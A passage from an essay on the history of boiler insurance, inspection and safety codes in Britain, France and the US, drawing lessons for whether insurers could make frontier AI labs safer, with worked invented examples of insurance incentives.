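The committee's report appears in full in the California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916). The committee's chairman, John Stevens, was a consulting engineer who had served on the Massachusetts board. The other seven members were three boiler makers (including Meier), two professors, a steel producer and an insurance engineer named William Boehm. Seventeen advisers also approved the rules unanimously. About half represented makers of boilers or steam machinery, four came from ASME's railroad sub-committee, and one, S. F. Jeter, represented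 boiler insurance.

Insurers therefore had a say in the code but were far from controlling it. ASME later recognised HSB as an original contributor. Tinham (2014), in *HSB honoured by ASME for 100 years of boiler safety*, reports that HSB was the only insurer or inspection company among the four organisations ASME honoured for the code's centenary. HSB's specifications had given the industry a common starting point, but it is hard to tell how much of them survived into the code.

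The first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915, was 114 pages long. The committee wrote that its main purpose was to secure safe boilers, but that it had also tried to avoid "undue hardship" by staying close to existing practice. About eighty pages covered new boilers, and only five covered those already in use. The committee also asked ASME to appoint a permanent committee that would meet at least every two years, hear all interested parties and revise the rules as engineering advanced.

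Some engineers and company officials thought the code was too complicated or too much like regulation, and some manufacturers objected to its limits on pressure. Several railroad managers wanted separate inspection requirements for their boilers. In 1914 John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer involved in boiler manufacturing, wrote to ASME to protest against "propaganda for state control of boiler design", and accused the society of underhanded dealings and of trying to sabotage his company.

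### How the code got its legal force

Parker was right that the code would lead to state control, because ASME was a private society and could not make anyone follow its rules. A state could enforce the rules by adopting them. One of California's draft orders of 1916 made the ASME code part of the state's rules, with some changes for existing boilers. Hartford had a representative on each of the two sub-committees that drafted the orders, in San Francisco and Los Angeles, alongside boiler makers, city officials, trade unionists and large boiler users such as Standard Oil.

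The draft let owners keep an old boiler if it passed a thorough inspection. A new boiler without the ASME stamp needed a joint inspection by the state and another certified inspector. It also needed a safety factor of at least six, so a boiler calculated to burst at 600 pounds per square inch could operate at no more than 100.

California also proposed to use the insurers' inspectors. A boiler that an insurer inspected regularly would be exempt from the state's annual inspection if the insurer followed the state's rules, its inspectors passed a state examination, and it sent the state a copy of each annual report within 21 days. The insurer would also have to report immediately every boiler whose insurance it had refused, cancelled or discontinued, and explain why. The state would then know where to find such a boiler if its owner kept running it uninsured.

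Even with a common code, manufacturers still had to satisfy each state separately. The head of a society that campaigned for uniform boiler laws told other officials about a boiler with twenty-two stamps on it.

Carl Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, wanted inspectors in every state to meet the same standard. On 2 December 1919, he and six other chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. Myers summed up its aims as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". The board would commission qualified inspectors and let manufacturers register a boiler with it instead of getting a stamp from each state. By 1924, Brennan records, 338 inspectors held its commission and 20,000 boilers carried its stamp.

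All of Canada's provinces and 49 of the 50 US states have adopted at least parts of the code by law, according to ASME. More than 800 volunteers maintain it, and by 2001 it had grown to over 16,000 pages. Massachusetts General Laws' *Duties of Board of Boiler Rules* (2021) lets the state's board write its own rules or adopt those of "a recognized engineering organization".

The inspector who applies these rules often works for an insurance company. A draft of the Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *522 CMR*, the state's boiler regulations, defines an "authorized inspector" as an insurance company employee who holds both a state certificate and a National Board commission. In Missouri, insurers may inspect the boilers they cover, and state inspectors examine uninsured ones. The Missouri Division of Fire Safety's *Boiler & Pressure Vessel Safety* reports about 20,000 certificates a year and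 estimates that about 2,000 boilers and other pressure vessels are found in dangerous condition each year.

### France began with the state

French officials did not wait for insurers or engineers to develop rules of their own. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, dates the first French boiler standards to 1823, when the country had only about two hundred steam engines. Britain already had thousands, so a new standard there would have meant either altering many existing boilers or exempting them and giving their owners an unfair advantage. (Frontier AI labs are also few, which might make early rules easier to introduce.)

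The French interior minister first tried to ban high-pressure engines near homes. Industrialists objected, and the government turned to a scientific commission whose members included Laplace and Ampère. It proposed a safety valve that workers couldn't reach and metal plates that would melt if the boiler got too hot. In 1828 the state added a formula for the minimum thickness of the boiler's wall:

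*t = 0.018 × d × (n − 1) + 3*

Here *t* is the thickness in millimetres, *d* is the boiler's diameter in centimetres and *n* is the working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre across needed walls 10.2 millimetres thick at five atmospheres and 19.2 millimetres thick at ten. The rules were meant to give a safety factor of ten, so that a boiler would still be strong enough after years of wear. Fairbairn's association in Manchester recommended a factor of five.

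The French did less than the British to check how worn boilers were. A state mining engineer visited once a year, looked only at the outside and mostly checked that the required devices were present. British insurers typically made five visits a year, including one internal examination, and tracked the progress of corrosion. One insurer charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and only 3 shillings to insure it.

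The two kinds of inspector also had different incentives when assigning blame. An explosion made a French mining engineer look bad, and his report often blamed the workers. British insurers wanted the law to hold owners responsible, since this gave owners a reason to buy insurance.

An 1830 manual from a Paris engineering school criticized the standards for legally protecting owners who obeyed them, even though poor maintenance caused most accidents. The Illinois bill that would shield AI developers who publish safety reports is open to a similar objection.

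France gradually gave up its system. A decree of 1865 abolished the thickness rule and the mining engineers' annual inspections. Another in 1880 required a yearly internal and external examination but didn't specify who should do it, and owners' associations modelled on Fairbairn's took on part of the work. Between 1882 and 1892, France and Britain had almost the same rate of explosions, 4.8 a year for every 10,000 boilers in France and 4.9 in Britain, although the French explosions killed about twice as many people. These figures can't show which approach was better, because nobody had an exact count of Britain's boilers and France had relaxed its standards years earlier.

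### What happened in St Louis

On 3 April 2017 a steel tank full of hot, pressurised water burst at the Loy-Lange Box Company in St Louis, Missouri. It killed an employee, flew out of the building and crashed through the roof of a linen company about 520 feet away, where it killed three more people. The tank was part of the factory's steam system but was not a boiler.

Missouri's inspection law did not apply, because the state exempts cities that regulate boilers themselves. That week, Insurance Journal reported that St Louis relied on licensed engineers to watch over high-pressure boilers, and a spokeswoman for the mayor argued that this amounted to constant inspection. David Douin, the National Board's executive director, replied that an engineer could not be objective about his own employer's equipment, because his boss might ask him to put off a repair to finish a production run.

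The city's code required more than that. City inspectors had to examine every boiler and pressure vessel annually, according to *Pressure Vessel Explosion at Loy-Lange Box Company* (2022), the report of a five-year investigation by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency. The inspectors visited Loy-Lange's steam system four times in the tank's twenty years but never inspected the tank. The company had not registered it, although it stood right beside equipment that was registered with the city. The inspection office was short of staff and gave boilers low priority, partly because licensed engineers were already on site.

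Loy-Lange's insurer, FM Global, never inspected the tank either. It told the CSB that it employed 186 inspectors with National Board certification and had inspected pressure vessels in all fifty states. But it did not carry out official inspections in St Louis, which it attributed to the city's code. The CSB noted that the code did not prevent insurers from inspecting. FM Global also named twelve states that it said had no pressure vessel codes.

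A private inspector did see the tank once, in 2012, after its bottom leaked and a repair company welded in a patch. The company probably left metal around the patch that was less than half the required thickness. The inspector watched only the final pressure test, which the tank passed, and approved the repair. Hartford had warned in 1869 that a corroded boiler could pass such a test. In 2017 the old metal beside the patch gave way. At its thinnest, it measured about a twentieth of the required thickness.

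The CSB concluded that an inspection to normal industry standards could have prevented the explosion, if someone had acted on the findings. Missouri's law might not have been enough, because it required only an external inspection every two years and the corrosion was inside the tank. An inspector could have demanded an internal inspection, but only if they knew the tank existed.

FM Global had the staff and a financial reason to inspect the tank but did not. This suggests that insurers do many of their boiler inspections because the law requires somebody to do them and customers expect the service. St Louis's record shows that a legal requirement does not guarantee inspection. The city revised its code in 2018, but over nearly four years, including a break for the pandemic, it recorded only 590 inspections for its 794 registered boilers and vessels. An ordinance in force since November 2025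 requires annual inspections by people with a National Board commission, according to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2026).

### What only the state could supply

Insurers gave this system much of its practical knowledge. They had the inspection records and an early set of specifications, and they employed trained inspectors whom the states would otherwise have had to hire. Engineers from the insurer HSB still volunteer on ASME's committees, and one of its executives sits on an advisory committee of the National Board.

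Insurers could not stop an owner from running a boiler uninsured, but Missouri's law makes doing so much harder. Under Missouri Revised Statutes' *Inspection report, filed with chief inspector, when* (2019), a certificate based on an insurer's inspection becomes invalid when the insurance ends. Running a boiler without a valid certificate is a crime, with fines of up to $5,000 a day. If the state considers a boiler a danger to the public, it can also suspend the certificate until the boiler meets the rules, even if the insurer is willing to keep covering it.

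## Did insurers' inspections make boilers safer?

American states wrote boiler inspection into their laws, so it is hard to tell from their records what insurers achieved by themselves. Britain is a better test because inspection was voluntary there for forty years after insurers began inspecting boilers in 1859, and many factory owners went without. In 1900, Parliament was still debating whether to make inspection compulsory for factory boilers.

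### The British death toll

Deaths from boiler explosions kept rising for a decade after the first insurers opened. Bartrip takes these figures from the records of a parliamentary committee of 1870:

| Decade | Explosions | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1830s | 42 | 77 | 118 |
| 1840s | 104 | 209 | 338 |
| 1850s | 248 | 486 | 588 |
| 1860s | 483 | 710 | 926 |

Better records explain part of the increase in deaths, but between about 1840 and 1869 deaths rose faster than the total power of the country's stationary steam engines.

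Deaths from boiler explosions began to fall around 1870, even though boiler use was growing dramatically. Explosions killed 329 people between 1878 and 1885, or about 41 a year, compared with 71 a year in the 1860s. The improvement lasted. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, a Northumberland MP named Fenwick told the House of Commons in March 1900 that explosions had killed 502 people in the previous seventeen years, just under 30 a year.

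The number of explosions fell much less, from about 48 a year in the 1860s to 41 a year in 1878–85. In June 1895 James Bryce, the minister in charge of the Board of Trade, told Parliament that about one boiler in 2,000 exploded each year, the same proportion as in 1871. He admitted that he did not know how many boilers Britain had and had assumed a figure between 150,000 and 200,000. His department began receiving reports of non-fatal explosions in 1882, and earlier records probably missed many of them, so the rate could have looked steady even if boilers were getting safer.

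Deaths were harder to overlook, so the fall in deaths is better evidence of an improvement. But some of that fall may be due to better medical care, which would have saved some of the injured.

### The record of inspected boilers

Bartrip describes the safety records of the private inspection bodies as good. In 1896, according to Grace's Guide's summary of a report in *The Times*, Fairbairn's Manchester Steam Users' Association had recorded 44 explosions in the past year. Only one was in a member's boiler, and it had happened in "peculiar circumstances".

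The association's single explosion that year means little without the number of boilers it inspected. If Bryce's estimate was right, 44 explosions a year came to one for every 3,400 to 4,500 boilers. An association with 4,000 boilers would have expected about one explosion even if its inspections were useless. If it had 20,000, its boilers exploded about a fifth as often as average. One year is also too short to judge by, because a single extra explosion would have doubled the association's rate.

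Even a reliable rate would not show whether inspection made boilers safer, because owners chose whether to join. Evidence to the 1870 committee suggested that the firms paying for inspection already had managers who cared about safety and kept their equipment in good order. Because of this selection bias, comparing their boilers with everyone else's would give the inspectors credit for the managers' care.

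An invented example shows how misleading it can be. Suppose a country has 100,000 boilers, half with careful owners and half with careless ones. Each year, 2 in 10,000 of the careful owners' boilers explode, and 10 in 10,000 of the careless owners'. Insurers inspect 20,000 of the careful owners' boilers, and the inspections have no effect.

| Invented example | Boilers | Explosions a year | Rate per 10,000 |
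|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected, careful owners | 20,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Uninspected, careful owners | 30,000 | 6 | 2 |
| Uninspected, careless owners | 50,000 | 50 | 10 |
| All uninspected boilers | 80,000 | 56 | 7 |

The inspected boilers explode as rarely as the 30,000 uninspected boilers of careful owners, which are the fair comparison. They look three and a half times safer only when compared with all uninspected boilers. That wider comparison could also make inspection look less effective than it is, since an owner who knows his boiler is bad has more reason to insure it, though an inspection before the policy began would catch some of these owners.

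Insurers could also lower the explosion rate among the boilers they covered without making anyone safer. If an insurer dropped the boilers its inspectors found dangerous, the owners might keep running them, and any that exploded would count as uninsured.

### What an insurer could make an owner do

Charles Thompson, chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company, told the 1870 committee that his company had no power to condemn a boiler and could only refuse to renew its insurance. He knew of defective boilers that had stayed in use after the company stopped insuring them, sometimes with disastrous consequences.

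These cases are fairly good evidence that the inspectors could recognise danger, because they had rejected the boilers before the explosions. To judge how accurate they were, we would also need to know how many rejected boilers never exploded.

National Boiler had trouble getting full inspections even from the customers it kept. Thompson's colleague Henry Hiller said most owners were reluctant to lose output by stopping a boiler for a full examination. The company then had to end the policy or examine only the outside of the boiler.

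An insurer might also hesitate to insist on repairs. In June 1895 eleven boilers exploded together at Redcar, in the north-east of England, killing twelve men and injuring seven. The owner had insured the whole group for £500. The insurer had examined the boilers and recommended changes, but had not pressed the owner to make them. Fenwick told the Commons that the insurer had been afraid of losing the owner's business in a fiercely competitive market.

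Fenwick was arguing for government inspection and may have been guessing at the company's motive. But Sir Fortescue Flannery, an MP who thought private inspectors did their work extremely well, agreed that competition among insurers had harmed safety in some cases. Weil expects competition to keep an AI insurer's prices accurate, but at Redcar competition may have made the insurer less willing to enforce its own advice. The insurer also had only £500 at stake, so it had little to lose by keeping quiet.

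### How much of the fall could inspection explain?

Hiller estimated in 1870 that independent inspectors looked after fewer than 20,000 boilers. Estimates of the national total ranged from 100,000 to 200,000, so even by the lowest estimate, under 20% of British boilers were independently inspected.

Inspection is unlikely to explain most of the later fall in deaths, because so few boilers were inspected. Annual deaths were about 42% lower in 1878–85 than in the 1860s. Even if inspection had prevented every death from inspected boilers and nothing else had changed, the share of boilers under inspection would have had to rise from less than a fifth to about half to produce a fall that large. Inspection was imperfect and the number of boilers was growing, so the share would have had to rise even further.

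Boilers were also getting better for other reasons. In the 1850s makers began to brace the flat ends of boilers with long bolts and triangular plates. From 1865 mild steel, which could bear more tension, started to replace wrought iron. During the 1870s drilling and machine riveting became normal. Workers and managers may have become more careful, and the Employers' Liability Act of 1880 made employers responsible for more of their workers' injuries. Bartrip lists these changes alongside private inspection as possible causes and does not estimate how much each contributed.

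Insurers may also deserve some of the credit for the improvements in boilers. Any engineer could learn from the cases Marten published, including engineers who worked for uninsured owners. Counting only the boilers that insurers inspected would leave out this benefit, but nobody knows how many of the improvements would have happened without the insurers' advice.

Marten's list of 219 British explosions gives a rough idea of how many inspection might have prevented. He blamed 62 of them (28%) on faults that only periodic examination could have found. Adding the 95 he put down to faults of construction or repair brings the share that inspection might have prevented to 72%. A careful attendant should have prevented 54 of the rest. It seems optimistic to hope that examination would have caught nearly all of these too, because an inspector who came five times a year could warn an attendant about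 a bad gauge but could not stop him from letting the water run low between visits.

Marten worked for an insurer, but Thomas Gray, a government official at the Board of Trade, later reached a similar view after reviewing the official inquiries held between 1882 and 1889. He found that explosions still happened mainly because boilers were unsound from age or corrosion, and that many owners had not tried to find out what condition theirs were in. In his opinion, the "only accidental thing" about many explosions was how long they had taken to happen.

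An explosion at Halifax in May 1895 fits his description. It killed five men, and the official investigator reported that corrosion had left parts of the boiler as thin as an old sixpence. The court of inquiry thought an ordinary person could have seen the danger, but nobody had examined the boiler.

### Why inspection stayed voluntary

So many boilers went uninspected partly because the private inspection bodies fought to stop Parliament from requiring inspection. In April 1869 three MPs introduced a bill that would have let the Board of Trade set up a national system to register, inspect and test boilers. The Manchester association sent the Home Secretary counter-proposals, under which coroners would call two independent engineers after a fatal explosion.

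Hiller wrote to the Board of Trade that government inspection would be expensive and inconvenient, and that its regulations would hinder better boiler designs. He wanted the government to recommend private inspectors instead, and to warn owners who did without them that they would be liable for any injuries. In July, board members of another insurer, the Boiler Insurance and Steam Power Company, went to London to lobby MPs. The bill's sponsors withdrew it in August without a debate, probably because of this pressure, according to Bartrip.

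A second bill failed the next year, and Parliament appointed a committee to study the problem. Its chairman, John Hick, also sat on the Manchester association's committee, and nine of the parliamentary committee's members represented seats in Lancashire, where several of the inspection companies were based. In 1871 the parliamentary committee rejected compulsory inspection because it thought preventable explosions were too rare to justify it and feared that owners would feel less responsible for safety.

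That fear was common at the time and also appeared in the *Bradford Observer*. But the committee's own proposals would also have been good for the insurers' business. They would have required an owner whose boiler exploded to prove that the cause was beyond his control, which would have given owners a strong reason to pay for inspections. Parliament did not pass these proposals either.

Trade unions took up the issue in the mid-1870s. They mainly wanted the government to test the people in charge of boilers, because they blamed misuse more than bad construction. After a series of serious explosions, including one at Batley that killed sixteen people, Parliament passed the Boiler Explosions Act of 1882. Its sponsor was Hugh Mason, a cotton-mill owner who had succeeded Fairbairn as the Manchester association's president.

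The act was modest. The Board of Trade had to be notified of each explosion, but it could choose whether to hold an inquiry. According to Hansard, the Earl of Derby assured the House of Lords that the board "had an option in the matter". The act did not require anyone to inspect a boiler before it exploded, or to test the person looking after it. It also left out boilers in homes and mines until 1890. Still, it was an improvement on the coroners' inquests, because the Board of Trade had engineers and could investigate explosions that killed nobody.

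The act came too late to have caused the first part of the fall in deaths. Its promoters hoped that the prospect of an inquiry would persuade owners to join an inspection association. By 1900 the Board of Trade had held 1,189 inquiries, and Fenwick argued that moral pressure had plainly not been enough. The inquiries blamed someone for all but one of the 68 explosions investigated in the previous year.

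During the 1880s several more bills for compulsory inspection, insurance or testing failed, largely because the private bodies opposed them. But by 1900 the Manchester association was backing a bill that would make inspection compulsory as long as private organisations controlled it. Fenwick's rival bill would have used government inspectors, because he believed they would have more authority to enforce their recommendations.

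Private inspection may therefore have protected the boilers it covered while helping to leave the others uninspected. Bartrip thinks it almost certainly delayed government action. It is hard to say by how long, because the government was not eager to take on the work anyway. In the 1860s, the Home Office and the Board of Trade each tried to leave boiler explosions to the other.

### American totals and locomotives

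By 1880 Hartford had been inspecting American boilers for fourteen years. Its records for that year, which appear in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, list 170 explosions across the country that killed 259 people and injured 555. Britain had 36 explosions and 71 deaths that year. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had 47 of the American explosions, far more than any other type of business.

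The yearly totals later grew. The engineering manual *Steam* gives 198 explosions for 1887. Winpenny's *Mill Hands and Boilers* cites Hartford data showing 365 in 1897, or one a day.

These figures show that explosions remained common three decades after insurance arrived, but not that Hartford's inspections failed. American industry was growing very quickly, later records may have been more complete, and the totals combine insured and uninsured boilers. Fitch blamed the high American casualties partly on this rapid growth and partly on a national habit of hurrying.

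Hartford's inspectors also continued to find many dangerous defects. They classed 9.6% of the defects they found in 1906 as dangerous, and 12.3% in 1915. The increase does not prove that boilers were deteriorating, because the inspectors may have become stricter or the company may have started insuring worse boilers.

Fitch noticed that locomotive boiler explosions fell after federal regulation began. Most locomotives were uninsured, so insurance is very unlikely to have caused the fall, which is some evidence that public rules could work without insurers. The evidence is weak because Fitch had only a year or two of results, gave no numbers, and did not say whether explosions of other boilers had fallen over the same period.

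### Separating a law from a trend

The statistics for steamboats are better. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, divided the number of explosions each year from 1825 to 1860 by the estimated number of miles that passengers and crew travelled on America's western rivers. This rate would not rise just because more people were travelling.

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after an explosion on the *Moselle* killed about 150 people near Cincinnati. The federal judges who appointed the inspectors knew little about steamboats, and many of the people who did had a financial interest in building them, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article that draws lessons for AI regulation. The inspectors' only pay for the work was a $5 fee from the boat's owner for each inspection.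 The law did not say how to inspect a boiler or what counted as safe, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent.

A second law in 1852 was much stricter. The government now paid the inspectors, who had to test each boiler every year at one and a half times its working pressure. The law limited working pressure to 110 pounds per square inch and required pilots and engineers to have licences.

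Langlois and colleagues used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while allowing for others. They allowed for the general trend over time, the average age of the boats and how crowded they were. The 1838 law had no detectable effect. The result for the 1852 law can be written like this:

*ln(explosions per million person-miles) = trend and other factors − 1.049 × R*

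R is 0 for years before 1853 and 1 from then on. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the explosion rate, subtracting 1.049 multiplies the rate by about 0.35. The rate after the law was therefore about 65% lower than the other factors would predict.

The average explosion rate had already fallen by about 80% between 1825–29 and 1847–51, before the law. Langlois and colleagues also projected this earlier trend forward. The actual rate was 77% below the projection in 1853, but only 42% below it in 1860. The law may therefore have brought forward some improvements that were coming anyway.

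Some of the fall after 1852 may also have come from better equipment. Steamboats often kept their fires burning at a dock, but the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the engine's main shaft and stopped when the boat did. In the years just before 1852, many boats adopted a separate pump that kept the water flowing. Langlois and colleagues checked the timing by testing other years as the date of the change. They found no significant effect for 1848 or 1850, and a weaker one for 1854 and 1856. This timing fits the law fairly well, but eight years of data cannot fully separate the law's effect from that of other changes around the same time.

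Even the stricter law depended on enforcement. When the steamboat *Sultana* exploded in 1865, it had a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people on board. In 1871 Congress put the inspectors under a central authority to make enforcement more consistent.

Nobody seems to have done a similar study of boiler insurance. Such a study would need yearly counts of insured and uninsured boilers, and a way to compare owners who were equally careful. Ideally, it would cover a place where insurance arrived suddenly while the law and the technology stayed the same. Britain's records would make this difficult, since even the minister responsible had to guess how many boilers there were.

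The case for the insurers therefore rests mostly on evidence from individual boilers. Inspectors found plates that had worn thin and valves that were overloaded, and Hartford made owners repair such faults before it would insure them. This probably prevented some explosions, but we cannot tell from the boiler record how many. The record also does not support the idea that voluntary insurance was enough to make boilers safe, since most British boilers had no independent inspection in 1870 and owners could ignore what inspectors told them.

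AI insurers would be even harder to judge by their results. Britain had at least 100,000 boilers and dozens of explosions a year, and we still cannot measure what its insurers achieved. There are only a few frontier AI labs, and hopefully there will be very few disasters, so it might take decades of accident figures to tell a good inspector from a useless one. Until then, people would have to judge inspectors by the dangers they found and whether the labs fixed them.

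## When does an insurer reduce harm, and when does it encourage carelessness?

Manchester steam users feared that boiler insurance would encourage carelessness, and legal scholars still disagree about whether insurers reduce risk. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that private insurers often control risky behaviour better than governments or courts do. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers rarely make their customers safer than they would have been without insurance. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have since made a similar argument about AI.

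### Why insurers might outdo regulators

Once an insurer has sold a policy, it gains from every covered loss the customer avoids. It also has a reason to look for cheap precautions before the sale. If a $1,000 precaution would cut expected claims by $3,000, the insurer can require it, lower the premium by $2,000 and perhaps win the customer from a rival.

A government inspector has neither incentive. In a shorter version of their article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that an agency can keep using inaccurate information because it doesn't pay for the harm. An insurer that keeps misjudging risks loses money and may go out of business.

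Insurers can also let firms choose their precautions, whereas governments usually mandate them. A regulation might require every factory to install the same device, even where it does little good. An insurer can instead offer a discount equal to the losses the device would prevent, and each factory can decide whether the discount covers the cost. According to Ben-Shahar and Logue, some environmental insurers take up to 30% off the premium if a firm joins a private scheme with stricter rules and on-site audits.

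Some precautions mostly help other people, and an insurer with many customers is better placed to encourage them than any one customer. LoJack, a transmitter that makes a stolen car much easier to recover, deters thieves in general and so benefits other owners too. A single owner has little reason to pay for that wider benefit, but a company that insures many of the cars gains from it. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that insurers often gave a 20% discount for fitting LoJack. Car insurers also fund an institute that crash-tests new models, which no individual driver would do.

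There is some direct evidence that this kind of supervision works. Trout cites a US study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. These drivers were safer than average to begin with, but became 30% safer once monitoring started.

### Damage control

Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurers do many of these things, but object to calling them regulation because much of this work only undoes the moral hazard that the insurance created.

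The extra layer of containment at the imaginary lab is an example. Insurance removed the lab's financial reason to buy the layer, and the insurer's discount only restored it. The insurer's inspectors would have worked hard, but the public would have been exactly as safe as if the lab had never bought a policy.

Courts have long faced this trade-off. Abraham's *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention* describes them as ambivalent about liability insurance, because it makes victims more likely to be compensated but may leave the people who might injure them less worried about being sued.

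Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that insurers have enough reason to go beyond damage control. As Trout explains their argument, an insurer that makes a customer safer may also make that customer more attractive to competitors. Suppose an insurer spends $5 million improving a lab's security, and the lab's expected claims fall from $20 million a year to $10 million. A rival that spent nothing can now offer the lab a policy for $12 million a year. If the first insurer matched that price, it would earn only $2 million a year above expected claims, too little to recover its $5 million within two years.

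They are also unimpressed by deductibles, which Ben-Shahar and Logue count among the insurer's tools. They argue that a firm that pays the first $20 million of a claim is careful about that money because it is uninsured. Trout thinks this is fair but a little misleading, since even a small deductible can have a large effect on behaviour.

*The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) goes further than other critics, arguing that insurers can profit from making the world more dangerous because frightened people buy more cover. For instance, when cyber insurers pay ransoms, they finance more hacking, which increases demand for cyber insurance. This seems too strong as a general rule, given how much insurers spend on fire safety and crash tests. Still, insurers want losses to be predictable and well priced, and have no particular wish to eliminate them.

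Both sides have mostly argued by collecting examples. Ben-Shahar and Logue concede that some insurance encourages carelessness, and Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be quite good at preventing losses. Since both sides agree that insurers sometimes reduce harm, it would be more useful to work out when they do than to collect more examples.

### Trout's model

Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm and when they encourage carelessness. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up that would gain if people accepted the paper's conclusions, but finished the research before joining, and the start-up did not pay for it.

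The model starts with how careful a firm would be without insurance. In the ideal case, the firm expects to pay for all the harm it causes, so it keeps spending on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm. Insurance could not improve on this level of care, and could easily reduce it by covering some of the firm's losses.

Real firms often take less care than that. A firm may have too few assets to pay for a disaster, or may expect the government to rescue it. Its managers may plan to leave long before a rare accident is likely to happen, or may think accidents only happen to other firms. Trout calls these problems distortions.

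Insurance adds moral hazard, which can grow with the policy limit, but it also brings in an insurer that may inspect the firm, set conditions, adjust the premium and pay for safety research. Trout says insurance has a net regulatory effect if the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes. This standard is demanding because it compares the insured firm with the same firm uninsured, as Abraham and Schwarcz wanted.

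An insurer can do little to improve a firm that is already careful. Trout therefore expects insurance to do little about accidents that often hurt a firm's own customers, because complaints and lost business already push the firm to be careful. Trout expects it to help more with rare disasters that hurt outsiders, since the firm gets no such warning from the market. Research on pollution fits this pattern fairly well. Trout cites studies in which insurance against small, frequent pollution had little benefit or made firms more careless, and others in which insurance against major spills and leaking tanks reduced harm.

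Trout relied mainly on economic theory and did not try to measure any of these effects. The model helps us work out where insurance might reduce harm, but not by how much.

### A $200 million safeguard

An invented example shows how a distortion works and how much insurance might correct it. Suppose a lab has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and could cut that chance to 0.5% by spending $200 million a year on a safeguard. The safeguard would prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year (0.5% of $100 billion), so its benefit to society would be 2.5 times its cost.

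The lab, however, has only $10 billion to lose. A disaster would bankrupt it and leave its victims uncompensated for the other $90 billion. To the lab, the safeguard is therefore worth only 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million a year. If it considers only its own finances, it will decline the safeguard.

Now suppose the law requires the lab to carry $20 billion of insurance on top of its own assets, and the insurer prices it accurately. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $200 million a year without the safeguard and $100 million with it. The safeguard now saves the lab $100 million in premiums as well as the original $50 million, which triples the incentive but still isn't enough.

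| Money at stake in the disaster | What the safeguard saves the lab each year | Worth $200 million? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (the lab's own assets) | $50 million | No |
| $30 billion (with $20 billion of insurance) | $150 million | No |
| $40 billion | $200 million | Just breaks even |
| $100 billion (the whole harm) | $500 million | Yes |

The lab will buy the safeguard only if at least $40 billion is at stake. A $20 billion policy would therefore change the decision only for a lab with between $20 billion and $40 billion of its own to lose. A poorer lab would still refuse, and a richer one would have bought the safeguard without the policy.

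All this assumes the insurer can tell whether the safeguard works. If it can't, it will charge the same premium either way, and the lab will again save $50 million.

The same policy could make the lab more careless about smaller accidents, as with the extra layer of containment, unless the insurer rewarded its precautions. Weil would avoid this by having the insurance pay only after the lab had used up its own assets.

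### What makes an insurer try harder

An insurer with thousands of small customers can't afford to study each of them. Jon Hanson and Kyle Logue, whose work Trout draws on, found that insurers that cover consumers for minor product accidents rarely do much to prevent them. Manufacturers are fewer and keep better records, so their insurers can do more to prevent accidents. Frontier AI labs are fewer still, so an insurer could reasonably assign a team to each one.

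The size of the policy matters too. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Similarly, boiler insurers sometimes thought that a £100 policy did not justify an inspection. In a new market, an insurer might also prefer to sell small policies and wait to see what claims come in, but it can't do that with a possible $20 billion loss.

Trout thinks specialist insurers do better than general ones because they build expertise in one industry. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, keeps nuclear engineers on its permanent staff. One insider warned Trout that an insurer selling AI cover alongside fire and motor policies might just give the AI work to someone who is already busy.

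Most of the best-known cases of insurers reducing harm have involved mutuals, which belong to their policyholders. An ordinary insurer makes money for its shareholders, who may not care whether claims fall as long as premiums cover them. The policyholders of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to monitor each other's safety. They also know their industry well and are harder to fool.

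But the AI labs that owned a mutual would all want the industry to grow, and they might all underestimate the same danger. The Manchester association, which belonged to steam users, spent years opposing government inspection.

Competition may push an insurer to offer better safety advice, but it also lets rivals take the benefit, a problem that Abraham and Schwarcz identified. Trout cites Gebhard Kirchgässner's work on Swiss housing insurance as evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. A monopoly insurer has no competitor to lure away the customers it has made safer.

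A monopoly insurer would also have more power over the lab deciding whether to buy the $200 million safeguard. The safeguard would raise the lab's expected annual costs from $300 million ($200 million in premiums and $100 million in losses of its own assets) to $350 million ($200 million for the safeguard, $100 million in premiums and $50 million in losses). If one of several insurers made the safeguard a condition of cover, the lab would go to another that didn't. If the law required the insurance and only one company sold it, the lab would have to accept the condition or stop.

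### Reducing lawsuits instead of harm

A liability insurer can save money by preventing accidents or by making it harder for victims to win in court. Trout considers the second the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail.

Insurers sometimes do more to protect their clients from lawsuits than to prevent harm. Shauhin Talesh found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them to avoid being sued, and did less to improve the workplace. According to Trout, after some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, in case the findings become evidence of negligence. This helps the company in court but makes it more likely to repeat the same mistake.

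Suppose an AI lab has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident, and its victims would have a 60% chance of proving negligence. Its insurer expects to pay $6 million a year and is considering two ways to reduce that:

- **Better safety:** for $1 million a year, the lab could cut the chance of an accident to 0.8%. This would prevent an average of $2 million of harm and save the insurer $1.2 million.
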